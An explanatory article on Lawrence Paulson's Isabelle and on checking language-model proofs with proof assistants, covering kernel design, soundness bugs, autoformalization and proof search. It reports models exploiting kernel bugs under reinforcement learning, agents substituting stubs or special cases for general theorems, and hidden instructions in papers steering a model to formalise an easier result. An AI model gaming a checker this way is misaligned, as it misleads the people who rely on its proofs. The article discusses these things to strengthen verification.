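# Lawrence Paulson on pairing language models with proof assistants

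## What a proof assistant checks, and why Paulson relies on it

Lawrence Paulson is a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge who built Isabelle, one of the older proof assistants still in wide use. A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and it checks each step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that in practice a computer has to do the checking. Language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write formal proofs in large numbers, and Paulson's work bears on when people should believe them.

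Paulson arrived in Cambridge in 1982 to join a project under Robin Milner and Mike Gordon. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, recalls telling Gordon that it would be great to formalise the Prime Number Theorem one day. The software of the time had no negative numbers, and its users could not write 2+2=4. Development of Isabelle began in earnest in 1986. Isabelle/HOL, the version that Paulson and his collaborators mostly use, came out in 1991 and was mainly the work of Tobias Nipkow. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which variables can range over functions and sets as well as numbers. Jeremy Avigad proved the Prime Number Theorem in Isabelle in 2005, and Paulson later used it to prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Isabelle is also much used outside mathematics. A million lines of Isabelle proof support seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. In December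 2025 Amazon Web Services announced a security component supported by 260,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, and Paulson worked on that project.

From September 2017 Paulson led ALEXANDRIA, a six-year project funded by the European Research Council to make proof assistants useful to working mathematicians. In the proposal, part of which he reproduces on the project's web page, *ALEXANDRIA*, he bluntly criticized the existing systems because their proofs were unreadable, they struggled with simple tasks such as evaluating limits, and they lacked much basic mathematics. He promised large libraries, ways to search them, help with building long proofs, and sound computer algebra. He also planned to borrow techniques from machine learning and natural language processing. This part was speculative and involved mining the libraries for "proof idioms". In *The End (?) of the ALEXANDRIA project*, written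 on the last day of the grant in 2023, Paulson admitted that when he wrote the proposal in 2016 he "had no idea how such things could be done". He attributed the results to luck in the people he attracted to the team, which included Wenda Li, Yiannos Stathopoulos and Albert Jiang. By the end the group had produced 33 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs, the refereed online collection of Isabelle developments, and a series of papers on having machines translate and prove mathematics. Paulson described the work on machine translation and proof as promising and still at the research stage.

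### The kernel

Isabelle takes its basic design from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant first announced in 1975. LCF stands for Logic for Computable Functions, a formalism for reasoning about small programs that, according to Paulson, nobody liked. Milner's design for the software stayed in use longer than the formalism did.

LCF came with its own programming language, ML (for "metalanguage"), which offers abstract data types. An abstract data type hides how its values are built, so other code can hold them and pass them around but can create new ones only by calling the functions the type supplies. Milner made "theorem" an abstract data type called thm and supplied the axioms and inference rules of the logic as its functions. This small protected part of the program is the kernel. As a result, according to the preface to the LCF manual, "only inferences can compute such values", however complex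 the procedures that people program on top. Paulson (2012) put the preface on a slide in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*.

A derivation of two steps shows the mechanism. Suppose the library already holds these theorems, where the sign ⊢ marks a value of type thm:

- ⊢ for all n, if n is even then n × n is even
- ⊢ 6 is even

The goal is to prove that 6 × 6 is even.

1. The user's program calls the rule of specialisation, which takes a theorem that begins "for all n" and puts a chosen term in place of n. With 6 as the term, the kernel returns a new theorem: ⊢ if 6 is even then 6 × 6 is even.
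2. The program calls modus ponens, the rule that takes a theorem "if P then Q" together with a theorem P and returns Q. The kernel compares the condition "6 is even" with the library theorem, finds that they match, and returns ⊢ 6 × 6 is even.

If the program mistakenly supplies "4 is even" at the last step, the comparison fails, and modus ponens stops with an error and returns no theorem. The program also can't just write down "7 is even" and label it a theorem, because the kernel has no function that turns a bare sentence into a value of type thm.

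Real proofs take very many such steps, so people write programs, called tactics, to choose them. A tactic may be badly written, or may guess, but a wrong guess only leads to a failed attempt and some lost time. Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, says that ML's abstraction barriers make it "impossible to cheat".

Milner's design also meant that the system did not have to keep a proof once the kernel had checked it. This mattered in the 1970s, when memory was scarce and large proofs filled it up. Paulson still criticizes Lean and Rocq, two other proof assistants, for storing each proof as a data structure called a proof object. He thinks it is "nuts" to use tens of megabytes for giant terms that denote nothing. However, a second, independently written program can check a stored proof object, an advantage Lean's developers emphasized in 2026.

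### Isar and Sledgehammer

LCF users typed their proofs in ML. Isabelle changed this when it added Isar, a language for structured proofs that borrows heavily from Mizar, a Polish system dating from 1973. An Isar proof states its intermediate claims, so the derivation above would include the sentence "if 6 is even then 6 × 6 is even", followed by the conclusion and a note of how it follows. This layout is meant for people, and the kernel can check the proof without it.

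Sledgehammer handles steps that are too tedious to spell out. It picks library facts that look relevant to the current goal, translates them and the goal into the format of external automatic provers, and waits for one to succeed. Those provers are large, heavily optimised programs, and a bug in one could produce a wrong answer. Isabelle therefore uses the answer only as a hint. It takes the facts that the external prover used and tries to reconstruct a proof from them with its own methods, which must go through the kernel like everything else, and the goal remains unproved if the reconstruction fails.

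Isabelle's users had long worked with powerful tools they did not trust before language models came along. A model that writes Isar text is like an external prover in this respect. Its output is a proposal, and the kernel either derives the theorem from it or does not.

### The argument for checking

Paulson's argument for checking a language model's proofs with a proof assistant is spread over several texts and is reconstructed here. Its premises are that published proofs contain errors that readers miss, that the proof assistant's kernel accepts only valid derivations, and that acceptance does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. If all three hold, a proof that passes the check deserves the same confidence whether a model or a mathematician wrote it, and more confidence than a mathematician's proof that nobody has checked formally.

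Paulson makes the claim about errors outright at the start of the ALEXANDRIA proposal, which adds that proofs can now be hundreds of pages long and combine several specialisms, making them almost impossible to check. In *ALEXANDRIA*, a blog post about the project, Paulson (2021) points to the footnotes on page 118 of Thomas Jech's *The Axiom of Choice* (1973), a list of doubtful results that he says "doesn't inspire confidence". He also cites the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky, whose public worries drew attention to mathematicians' errors. While formalising quantum computation for ALEXANDRIA, Hanna Lachnitt and Yijun He found a longstanding error in a highly cited article. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, which Paulson wrote with Bayer, Benzmüller and others, says that proofs have become sophisticated enough to stretch the limits of what people can comprehend.

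These examples don't establish an error rate, and Paulson gives a reason to think the damage is limited. In his experience, the statement of a theorem tends to be correct even when the proof is a mess, degenerate cases aside, because mathematicians understand the things they work with better than they write about them. This weakens the case for checking every line of human mathematics. It is much less reassuring for a language model, because a reader cannot assume that the model understands the subject as a mathematician does. Paulson does not draw that inference in the 2021 post, which predates ChatGPT.

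Paulson has made one point most often, in the 2012 slides, the 2025 history and the 2026 post on Lean: the kernel accepts only valid derivations. This is a claim about the kernel's design. Whether a given kernel works as designed depends on its code, the compiler and the machine that runs it.

Because of this design, a proof assistant checks a proof the same way no matter who or what wrote it. The LCF preface comes close to saying this with the phrase "whatever complex procedures are defined", though Milner's group was thinking of hand-written tactics. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, has made the same point with language models in mind. In *Lean*, the slides of an April talk, de Moura (2026) tells his audience that "You only need to trust the small kernel" and that they don't need to trust him or his automation.

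The check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. Somebody still has to read the statement and confirm that it expresses the intended mathematics. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura calls this a human contract that no automation can remove.

### Broken proofs

In his January 2026 blog post *Broken proofs and broken provers*, Paulson described the ways a checked proof can still mislead its reader. One of his examples requires no fault in the software. Suppose a theorem assumes "for all z, z is not 0". Taking z = 0 gives "0 is not 0", which contradicts 0 = 0. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so under that assumption the kernel will certify both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation in a few lines each.

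Each of those steps is valid, but the kernel has certified only the conditional "if no z is 0, then Fermat's Last Theorem holds", which is true but useless because the condition never holds. This mistake is easy to make when someone has one particular nonzero z in mind but writes the assumption for all z. A person may become suspicious when a hard theorem is proved too quickly, but a program that searches for any proof doesn't check for this, and the shortest proof often uses the contradiction.

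Wrong definitions do similar harm, because the kernel checks proofs using a term's definition, regardless of its name. If someone defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, and forgets to exclude 1, then every theorem about "primes" in that development is about a set that also contains 1.

One of Paulson's examples is a student's proof that went into a loop. The kernel had accepted nothing, because an inference rule produces a theorem only when it finishes. The risk is that someone sees no error message and assumes the proof succeeded.

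Proof assistants can also have soundness bugs, which let them accept a proof of something false. These bugs contradict the premise that the kernel accepts only valid derivations. Paulson lists examples in Isabelle itself from 2005, 2015 and 2025, but says that, to his knowledge, none of the cases in the post had any practical effect.

That claim comes from someone who has watched the system for forty years, and there is good reason to expect it to be right. People who formalise a theorem usually believe it already, and they often work from a textbook. To reach a false result, they would have to hit a fault by accident in an otherwise sensible proof and then fail to notice that the result was absurd. Three faults in two decades, all harmless as far as anyone knows, is a fine record for a system used this way.

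### Models that search for faults

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's ability to prove theorems. The model makes many attempts, the proof assistant checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce proofs like the accepted ones. Because the reward depends on acceptance, a proof that exploits any fault in the checker gets the same reward as a valid one. Over millions of attempts, a model may use parts of the software that no person would. De Moura's April slides quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning "is just so good at finding these backdoors".

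On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. The proof was invalid, but Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in how the official kernel handled certain type definitions. Nanoda made that check, but an unrelated bug let the proof through. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a plainly false statement, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed a week earlier, so only people with an outdated copy were exposed.

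It is unclear how the proof came to exploit both gaps. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

The notes for the 21 August release of Lean (2026) describe several further repairs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of the faults with the help of the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits of it, and nanoda caught both. A bogus proof exploiting another fault got past both Lean and nanoda. Some of the faults were outside the logic, in memory management and in a library for arithmetic on large numbers.

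These cases show that models can find faults that years of human use had not exposed. The harmlessness of earlier bugs is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a strong model writes a proof under pressure to have it accepted. No case here involves a model known to have gotten a false theorem past its trainers during reinforcement learning, and Selsam's reports came from people who disclosed what their models had found.

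Paulson responded at once with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a 30 July post on his blog, Machine Logic. He opens by saying that he does not wish to gloat. Soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle too, he writes, and for all he knows "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". The title refers to a real difference in design. Lean's kernel handles recursive type definitions itself, and the Collatz bug was in that code. In Isabelle/HOL, code outside the kernel constructs such types from simpler notions, so a mistake there should make the construction fail. This is an argument for small kernels in general. It is weaker as evidence for Isabelle in particular, because Lean has had far more attention from AI developers and fewer models have tested Isabelle's kernel. According to de Moura's slides, every AI system that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal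 proofs used Lean.

De Moura answers the objection by adding more checkers and proving things about them. In October he announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that Lean would come with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One of these kernels, con-leche, has been proved consistent. Everything it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a structure in which the accepted statements are true, and no falsehood can have such a model. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision from Breitner. Since a compiler bug could still undermine con-leche, Breitner had AI translate it into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false theorem would then have to exploit matching faults in two unrelated compilers. The extra safety also takes little time,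 since con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

This is a strong reply, but it has two weaknesses. First, the four checkers are not fully independent, because the treatment of type definitions in one of them, lean4lean, was copied from the official kernel, along with the Collatz bug. Second, the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a fault in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. Both weaknesses matter less as the number of separately written checkers grows. Anyone can also run an old proof through a corrected kernel to see whether it still passes.

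All of this depends on people running the checks. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who did most to bring Lean to his colleagues, discussed this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on his blog, Xena. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Three had since been retracted, all for a sign error and all among the papers without Lean code. Buzzard thinks Lean code is an important signal, but that the reader has to run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it. He notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for the OpenAI papers.

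## Translating mathematics into formal language, and whether the translation is right

Most mathematics exists only in ordinary language, and a proof assistant can't check it until somebody has translated it into a formal language. Autoformalization means doing this translation by machine. It involves translating a statement, such as "there is no rational number whose square is 12", and turning its ordinary proof into a formal proof of the translated statement.

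The kernel can check the proof even if the model badly misread the textbook's argument, but it can't check whether the translated statement is faithful to the original's meaning, because it has only the formal version. Checking faithfulness takes a person or some test outside the logic.

### Paulson's trial with DeepSeek

In July 2025 Paulson tried a small translation on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. His message to the Isabelle developers' mailing list appears in a reply by another member, humamalhusaini (2025), *DeepSeek experiment*. Paulson asked DeepSeek to restate a theorem about n-dimensional real vectors for abstract Euclidean spaces, giving only the header, which is the statement without the proof. Both versions were in Isabelle's language, so the task was easier than translating from English, but the result raises the same question of whether the translation is faithful.

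The theorem is about a box in space with corners a and b. A shear slants the box by adding coordinate n of every point to coordinate m. According to the theorem, the slanted box is measurable and has the same volume as the original. An abstract Euclidean space has no numbered coordinates. It has a set of perpendicular unit vectors called Basis, and the inner product of x with one of them gives the coordinate of x in that direction. The header had to change as follows:

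| | Real vectors | Abstract Euclidean space |
|---|---|---|
| Type of the corner a | `real^'n` | `'a::euclidean_space` |
| Coordinate n of x | `x$n` | `x ∙ n` |
| Building a vector from coordinates | `χ i. …` | a sum over Basis of each coordinate times its basis vector |
| What m and n are | indices, as their type guarantees | vectors, with the added assumptions `m ∈ Basis` and `n ∈ Basis` |

DeepSeek's first attempt was nearly right but clunky, and it referred to something non-standard. After more prompting, it produced a version that Paulson judged correct as far as he could tell, adding, "Isabelle accepts it." He remembered that the same job had once taken him most of an hour.

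The two added assumptions are easy to overlook. Suppose DeepSeek had left out `n ∈ Basis`. The real line is a Euclidean space whose only basis vector is 1, so m could be 1 and n could be 2. The map would then send x to x + 2x, tripling the length of the interval from 0 to 1, and the theorem would be false. Isabelle would have accepted this header too, because it accepts any header whose symbols exist and whose types fit together.

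Anyone who tried to prove the false version would have gotten stuck and perhaps found the gap. Other mistakes don't prevent a complete proof. If the header had assumed that m is *not* in Basis, no coordinate would match m and the map would leave every point where it was, so the theorem would be true and easy to prove but worthless.

Paulson did not port the proof, which was long and complicated, and he wrote that he would be surprised if DeepSeek could get it right. The evidence that the header is correct is therefore his own reading of it, which is good evidence because he knows the library and had done the task before. DeepSeek's commentary can't replace that reading, because it wrongly described the new version as more type-safe. The new version is less type-safe, since its header needs two written assumptions to replace what the old types guaranteed.

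### Well-formed and wrong

Three years earlier, members of Paulson's ALEXANDRIA team had helped measure how often a well-formed translation is also faithful. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex a few competition problems paired with Isabelle versions, then asked them to translate new ones. Many competition problems ask for a number instead of stating a proposition, so the team appended the answer to these questions.

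Codex handled some hard cases well. One Olympiad problem asks for a proof that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex correctly translated this as a theorem that assumes such an f and concludes False. But of 150 problems that the team inspected by hand, Codex translated only 38 (about 25%) perfectly. Of its 3,908 translations from the same collection, 3,363 (86%) were syntactically correct, so most well-formed translations must have been wrong in some way.

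The most common fault was a mismatch between an ordinary phrase and Isabelle's name for the same idea. For example, when Codex translated "an arbitrary product of compact spaces is compact", it used a product sign that did not distinguish products of numbers, sets and topological spaces. Isabelle has a separate notion, `product_topology`, for the product of topological spaces.

Imperfect translations were still useful for training. Wu and colleagues had a theorem prover attempt all 3,363 statements and retrained it on the proofs it found, which raised its score on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 29.9% to 35.2%. A prover can learn from a true statement even if it is a mistranslation, but a mathematician can't use that statement to find out whether the original theorem holds.

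Training examples were scarce because few people can translate mathematics into a formal language by hand. Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023), in *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, worked in the opposite direction, using GPT-4 to translate 244,000 statements from the Archive of Formal Proofs and 88,000 from Lean's Mathlib into English for roughly $3,500. Translating into English is easier because a formal statement has to spell everything out. In English, one can write that two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 sum to 3 and leave the reader to assume that the roots are different, but the formal version can't be proved unless it includes that assumption.

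They then trained an open model, LLaMA 33B, on the pairs and tested it on 100 new problems. Two expert users of proof assistants graded the output without knowing which model had produced it. Between 16% and 18% of the translations needed little or no correction, up from none before training. Isabelle accepted more statements from a model trained only on the Isabelle pairs than from the model trained on both languages (36% against 24% on miniF2F), but the graders found fewer of them usable. This is partly because Isabelle accepts variables with no declared type. In one case the model trained on both languages turned the sentence "Let p be an odd prime" into the name of the lemma, `let_p_odd_prime`, and left the assumption out.

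Jin Peng Zhou, Wenda Li and others use translation differently in *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024), where Isabelle helps to choose among a model's informal answers to a problem. The translation must still be faithful, because a wrong answer can pass if the question is mistranslated into one for which that answer is correct.

### A topology textbook

These projects translated single statements. By early 2026, coding agents, which are language models that run programs and edit files for hours, were translating a whole book, including its proofs. In 2014 Josef Urban, who thinks he probably coined the word "auto-formalization" that year, guessed that it would take 25 years to become usable. His paper *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes how he set agents to work on James Munkres's *Topology*, a standard textbook, using Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant by Chad Brown.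 A script monitored the session and sent the same short prompt whenever nothing had changed for a minute. The two weeks cost about $100 in subscription fees.

Urban, Cezary Kaliszyk and others repeated the experiment in Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The source was 7,956 lines long and covered 39 sections of the book. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote all the definitions and statements and many of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the rest. No person wrote any of the code. In *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs*, Kaliszyk (2026) counts 78,277 lines of Isabelle after 19 active days. The Munkres paper's final count is 85,472 lines after 24 days, with 199 definitions and 806 proved results.

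The agents had a habit of guessing a proof method straight away. In a library with thousands of simplification rules, a wrong guess can set off minutes of useless search. The researchers therefore made the agents work in this order:

1. Write the skeleton of the proof in Isar, with the placeholder `sorry` at every step. Isabelle lets `sorry` stand in for a missing proof, so a file that contains one is unfinished.
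2. Build the file to confirm that the skeleton is well formed.
3. Run Sledgehammer on all the placeholders in one pass, with a limit of ten seconds each.
4. Replace each placeholder with the fastest proof that Sledgehammer found.
5. Where Sledgehammer found nothing, split the step into smaller claims and repeat.

The last `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, disappeared on 3 April. The kernel had then checked every proof, but it was still unclear whether 199 machine-written definitions and the statements built on them matched the book.

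In the Megalodon run, Urban found that the models sometimes wrote a stub or a special case in place of a general theorem. He considered this dangerous because a model that later lost track of the shortcut would treat the simplified version as the full theorem. He therefore prompted the agents to look for such cases and repair them. The agents also wrote the number and location of the original above each statement so that a reader could compare the two, a practice that continued in the Isabelle run. Bryant and colleagues added a qualitative evaluation of the mathematics. These measures are reasonable but fall short of an independent reading of every definition. In his July slides, Kaliszyk still listed "Does the autoformalization make sense?" as remaining work.

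The proofs give some evidence that the definitions are right. One of the hardest results is the Nagata–Smirnov theorem, that a space is metrizable exactly when it is regular and has a certain kind of basis. Munkres's definition of "regular" requires single points to be closed. If an agent had left that out, the theorem would have been false and no proof could have succeeded, because a two-point space whose only open sets are the empty set and the whole space would meet the conditions without being metrizable. A definition used in many difficult theorems, especially ones of the form "exactly when", is therefore unlikely to be wrong. The proofs don't provide this check for a definition used only once, in a theorem that nothing else relies on.

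The agents built their own topology instead of using the one in Isabelle's library. This kept them close to Munkres, but it added definitions to check and made the proofs longer. Their proof of the Urysohn metrization theorem is 1,196 lines long, while an earlier proof by Mulligan and Paulson, which uses concepts already in the library, is 275 lines long.

In another experiment, Kaliszyk's group avoided the problem of faithfulness. They took an article that a person had written for the Mizar proof assistant, removed the proofs, kept the 204 statements and 35 definitions unchanged, and asked the agents only for new proofs. This shows how well agents prove things, but a person had already done the translation.

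Automatic tests can catch some mistranslations. The usual method is to ask another language model whether the formal statement agrees with the original. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds numerical checks and a test for contradictory assumptions. These found mistakes that every model judge had missed. A numerical check would work on the faulty version of Paulson's header above, since a single interval refutes it. The checks apply only to statements that a computer can evaluate numerically or that already have complete proofs, and much of a topology textbook has nothing to calculate.

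### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the result contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The only mathematics people wrote was that statement, which takes one line of Lean.

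The agents wrote every intermediate statement, and other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. These reviews caught several false statements early. On the last day, one reviewer missed a false lemma because it had argued for a case without computing it, and a second agent found the counterexample by computing it. The reviews saved effort, but confidence in the final theorem doesn't depend on them.

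How far the translation can be trusted depends on the checks made afterwards. The team rebuilt the whole proof as a single project and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool, comparator, checked that the proved theorem matched the one in a reference file that uses only Mathlib, and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The independent checker nanoda also accepted the proof.

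Under this arrangement, a mistranslation in an intermediate step cannot make the final result wrong. Suppose an agent had wrongly defined "modular", a central concept in the proof. If the chain of theorems still ended in the line about xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, that line would still be a theorem, because its symbols come from Mathlib and keep their usual meaning. A reader who wants to know only that Fermat's Last Theorem holds therefore needs to check only that line.

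The proof is less useful to a reader who wants the famous results along the way. It contains theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, but in restricted versions that cover only what the argument needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. This shortcut isn't available in the topology project, because almost every theorem in the book is there for its own sake.

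### Can checking supply mathematical justification?

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, the philosophers Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue that combining a language model with a proof assistant cannot give mathematicians what they need. They distinguish being well justified in believing a theorem from having *mathematical* justification for it. An expert's word can be very good evidence, and a test can show with overwhelming probability that a number is prime, but neither is a proof, even if the test goes wrong less often than mathematicians do. On their view, a model's proof does not provide mathematical justification either, however reliable the model becomes.

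Tanswell and Berg take one of their reasons from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. A model learns from finitely many examples, which always fit many different rules, so it could have learned an operation that matches addition in every case anyone has checked but differs in others. People also learn from finitely many examples, but Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way, whereas models already respond in strange and unpredictable ways.

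Their other main reason is practical. When a model writes the proof and a person checks it, the person has to spot rare mistakes in convincing text, which people are especially bad at. This gets harder as the model improves, because the mistakes become rarer.

Tanswell and Berg doubt that proof assistants solve these two problems, because a model also translates the proofs into formal language. If the proof assistant rejects a translated proof, the translation may be wrong. If it accepts one, the translation may have made the theorem trivial, added extra axioms or argued in a circle. Somebody could even hide instructions in a paper telling the model to formalise an easier result. A person must therefore inspect the formal text, which again means watching for rare mistakes.

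The best reply to Tanswell and Berg starts from a sentence they quote by the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who wrote that a model's unreliability does not matter when it produces formal proofs "of theorems we have already stated". Most of their objections fail when the theorem is already stated. A model with a deviant idea of addition can only propose steps, and the kernel checks them against the library's definition of addition. Comparator detects extra axioms, and a circular argument never yields a theorem. A hidden instruction might mislead the model but cannot change a statement that a person has fixed in advance. A rejected proof does not show that the mathematics is wrong, and the model can try again, as the topology agents did for most of their time. Tanswell and Berg note that a system might check a proof against a given theorem and answer that the translation could trivialise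 both, but that can't happen when a person wrote the formal theorem.

Some doubt about the software and hardware remains. But, as Tanswell and Berg acknowledge, mathematicians have largely accepted the Four Colour Theorem, whose proof relies on a computer checking a great many cases, and long human proofs depend on calculations that may be wrong. It is hard to see why a remote chance of error should disqualify the Fermat proof and not these other proofs.

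The objection is much stronger where models write the statements as well. Anyone who wants to rely on the topology development has to compare its definitions with those in Munkres, and because most of them will be fine, it is easy to miss any that are wrong. Tanswell and Berg also hold that proofs should give understanding, and a kernel does not provide that. The Fermat proof Anthropic released has more than 60,000 files and no comments, and Claude described it as "not readable as mathematics".

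## Searching for proofs with language models and Isabelle

Once someone has a formal statement they trust, they still have to find a proof. Isabelle can check every attempt, so a program can make thousands of them without supervision. Members of Paulson's ALEXANDRIA project and their collaborators worked on this kind of search from 2020 onwards. According to the project's final report, *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician*, on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, the team wanted something like GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types.

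### The loop

At any point in a proof, Isabelle can print the proof state, which lists the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A search program gives this text to a language model, which proposes the next line, and Isabelle runs it. If the line fails, Isabelle returns an error and the state doesn't change. If it works, Isabelle prints the new state and the program prompts the model again. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

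The model usually offers several possible lines, so the program must decide which branch to follow. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Thor*, used best-first search, which scores a branch by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its steps:

score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ

Suppose the model proposes two possible first lines for a proof, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and Isabelle accepts both. The program follows the first line, where the best continuation has probability 0.4. That branch now has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the program goes back to the line with 0.3. In the Thor experiments, the program stopped searching for a proof of a theorem after 300 calls to the model or 500 seconds.

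A model can also write the whole proof at once. *Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023), by researchers outside ALEXANDRIA, takes this approach and adds a repair step for proofs that Isabelle rejects.

Models often invent the names of lemmas. Isabelle reports an error when it can't find the name, and the search loses a few seconds. A proof can also state an intermediate claim that doesn't follow from the facts at hand, but the claim becomes a new goal that can't be proved from those facts, so the surrounding proof never finishes. The search program only has to watch for the placeholder `sorry` and for `oops`, a command that abandons a proof. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, counted an attempt as a success only if it contained neither command and Isabelle verified the original statement.

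### Predicting a missing claim

In *IsarStep*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) began with a smaller task than writing a proof. They removed one intermediate claim from an Isar proof and asked a model to restore it. For example, the usual proof that √2 is irrational goes from 2b² = a² to a = 2c for some whole number c, and the missing claim between them is that a is even.

Paulson was one of four authors, and this is the only system in this section that he helped write up. ALEXANDRIA funded him and Wenda Li, a postdoc on the project. Lei Yu of DeepMind and Yuhuai Wu of the University of Toronto were outside collaborators.

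The team trained its models on 820,000 examples from the Archive of Formal Proofs and Isabelle's standard library, and tested them on 5,000 others. A standard transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, restored the exact claim in 20.4% of cases. The team's own version, which processes each proposition separately before relating them to one another, reached 22.8%. Its score rises to 27.6% if it also gets credit for claims that differed from the original but that Sledgehammer could show to work.

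These predictions rarely helped Isabelle to prove anything new. In about 3,000 of the test cases, Sledgehammer could not prove the later fact from the earlier ones by itself, and adding the model's claim let it do so in only 61. Li and colleagues explained this by examining the 1,125 answers that were exactly correct. Sledgehammer could already prove 466 of those cases without help. In most of the others, the steps to and from the correct claim were still too large for Sledgehammer.

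### LISA, PISA and Thor

In 2021 Albert Jiang, Li, Jesse Michael Han and Wu moved on to generating complete proofs with LISA, a model that proposes Isabelle proof steps one at a time. Paulson lists Jiang as an "associated team member" of ALEXANDRIA. Han and Wu were outside collaborators. The four also built *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*, an interface that lets a program communicate with a running Isabelle session and extract proofs for training.

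PISA is also the name of the test set from this work, which consists of theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs that the researchers kept out of the training data. Many concern the correctness of software or hardware, so the set is closer to the everyday work of Isabelle's users than competition problems are. LISA proved 33.2% of the theorems.

Thor dealt with a particular weakness of such models. The Archive held more than 200,000 theorems, far too many to fit in a model's input, and the model was bad at guessing which ones it needed. When a step it proposed cited library facts, the step advanced the proof 1.9% of the time, against 28.2% for steps that cited none. Sledgehammer is good at finding facts, so Jiang and colleagues trained the model to call it:

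1. They ran Sledgehammer on the proof states in the training data.
2. Where it succeeded, they replaced the original proof step with a marker that means "call Sledgehammer".
3. They trained the model on the altered proofs, so that it learned which goals Sledgehammer can finish.
4. During a search, the program ran Sledgehammer whenever the model produced the marker.

On PISA, Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7% of the theorems, the model alone proved 39.0%, and at least one of them succeeded on 48.8%. Thor, which combines them, proved 57.0%, so 8.2% of the theorems needed both to work on the same proof. One of these theorems states that deleting the largest element of a non-empty weight-balanced tree, a data structure, reduces its size by one. The model chose an induction and simplified the cases, and Sledgehammer proved the rest.

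Only two of Thor's eight authors, Jiang and Li, are on ALEXANDRIA's list of members. Mateja Jamnik, also at Cambridge, supervised Jiang's doctorate, and the others came from Google, Stanford and Polish institutions.

### From an informal proof to a formal one

Thor chooses proof steps one at a time, whereas *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* starts from a plan for the whole proof, taken from ordinary mathematical writing. First, a person or a model drafts an informal proof. A separate model, OpenAI's Codex, then turns the draft into an Isar outline that states the intermediate claims and leaves their proofs open. Finally, automatic provers try to fill each gap. ALEXANDRIA again funded Jiang and Li, whose co-authors were mostly at Meta, Google and American universities.

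The team tested the method on miniF2F, which has 488 problems at high-school competition level, half of them reserved for testing. Sledgehammer, helped by 11 standard Isabelle tactics, proved 20.9% of the test half. With outlines based on human proofs, the same provers reached 39.3%, and with drafts by Google's Minerva model, they reached 38.9%. Codex had up to 100 tries at each problem. When it had to write complete formal proofs, with no prover to fill the gaps, it proved 30.3%.

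Jiang and colleagues then read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to accepted formal proofs. Only 29 were entirely correct, while 16 contained a clear mistake and 5 were nonsense that restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 faulty cases the provers had found a proof by themselves, and in the other 8 Codex had dropped or corrected the bad step. A formal proof that Isabelle accepts therefore establishes the theorem, but the English proof printed beside it may still be wrong.

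A small invented example shows how gaps and repairs work. The theorem is that n² + n is even for every natural number n, and the model's outline has two gaps:

```
theorem
  fixes n :: nat
  shows "even (n^2 + n)"
proof -
  have c1: "n^2 + n = n * (n + 1)"    (* gap 1 *)
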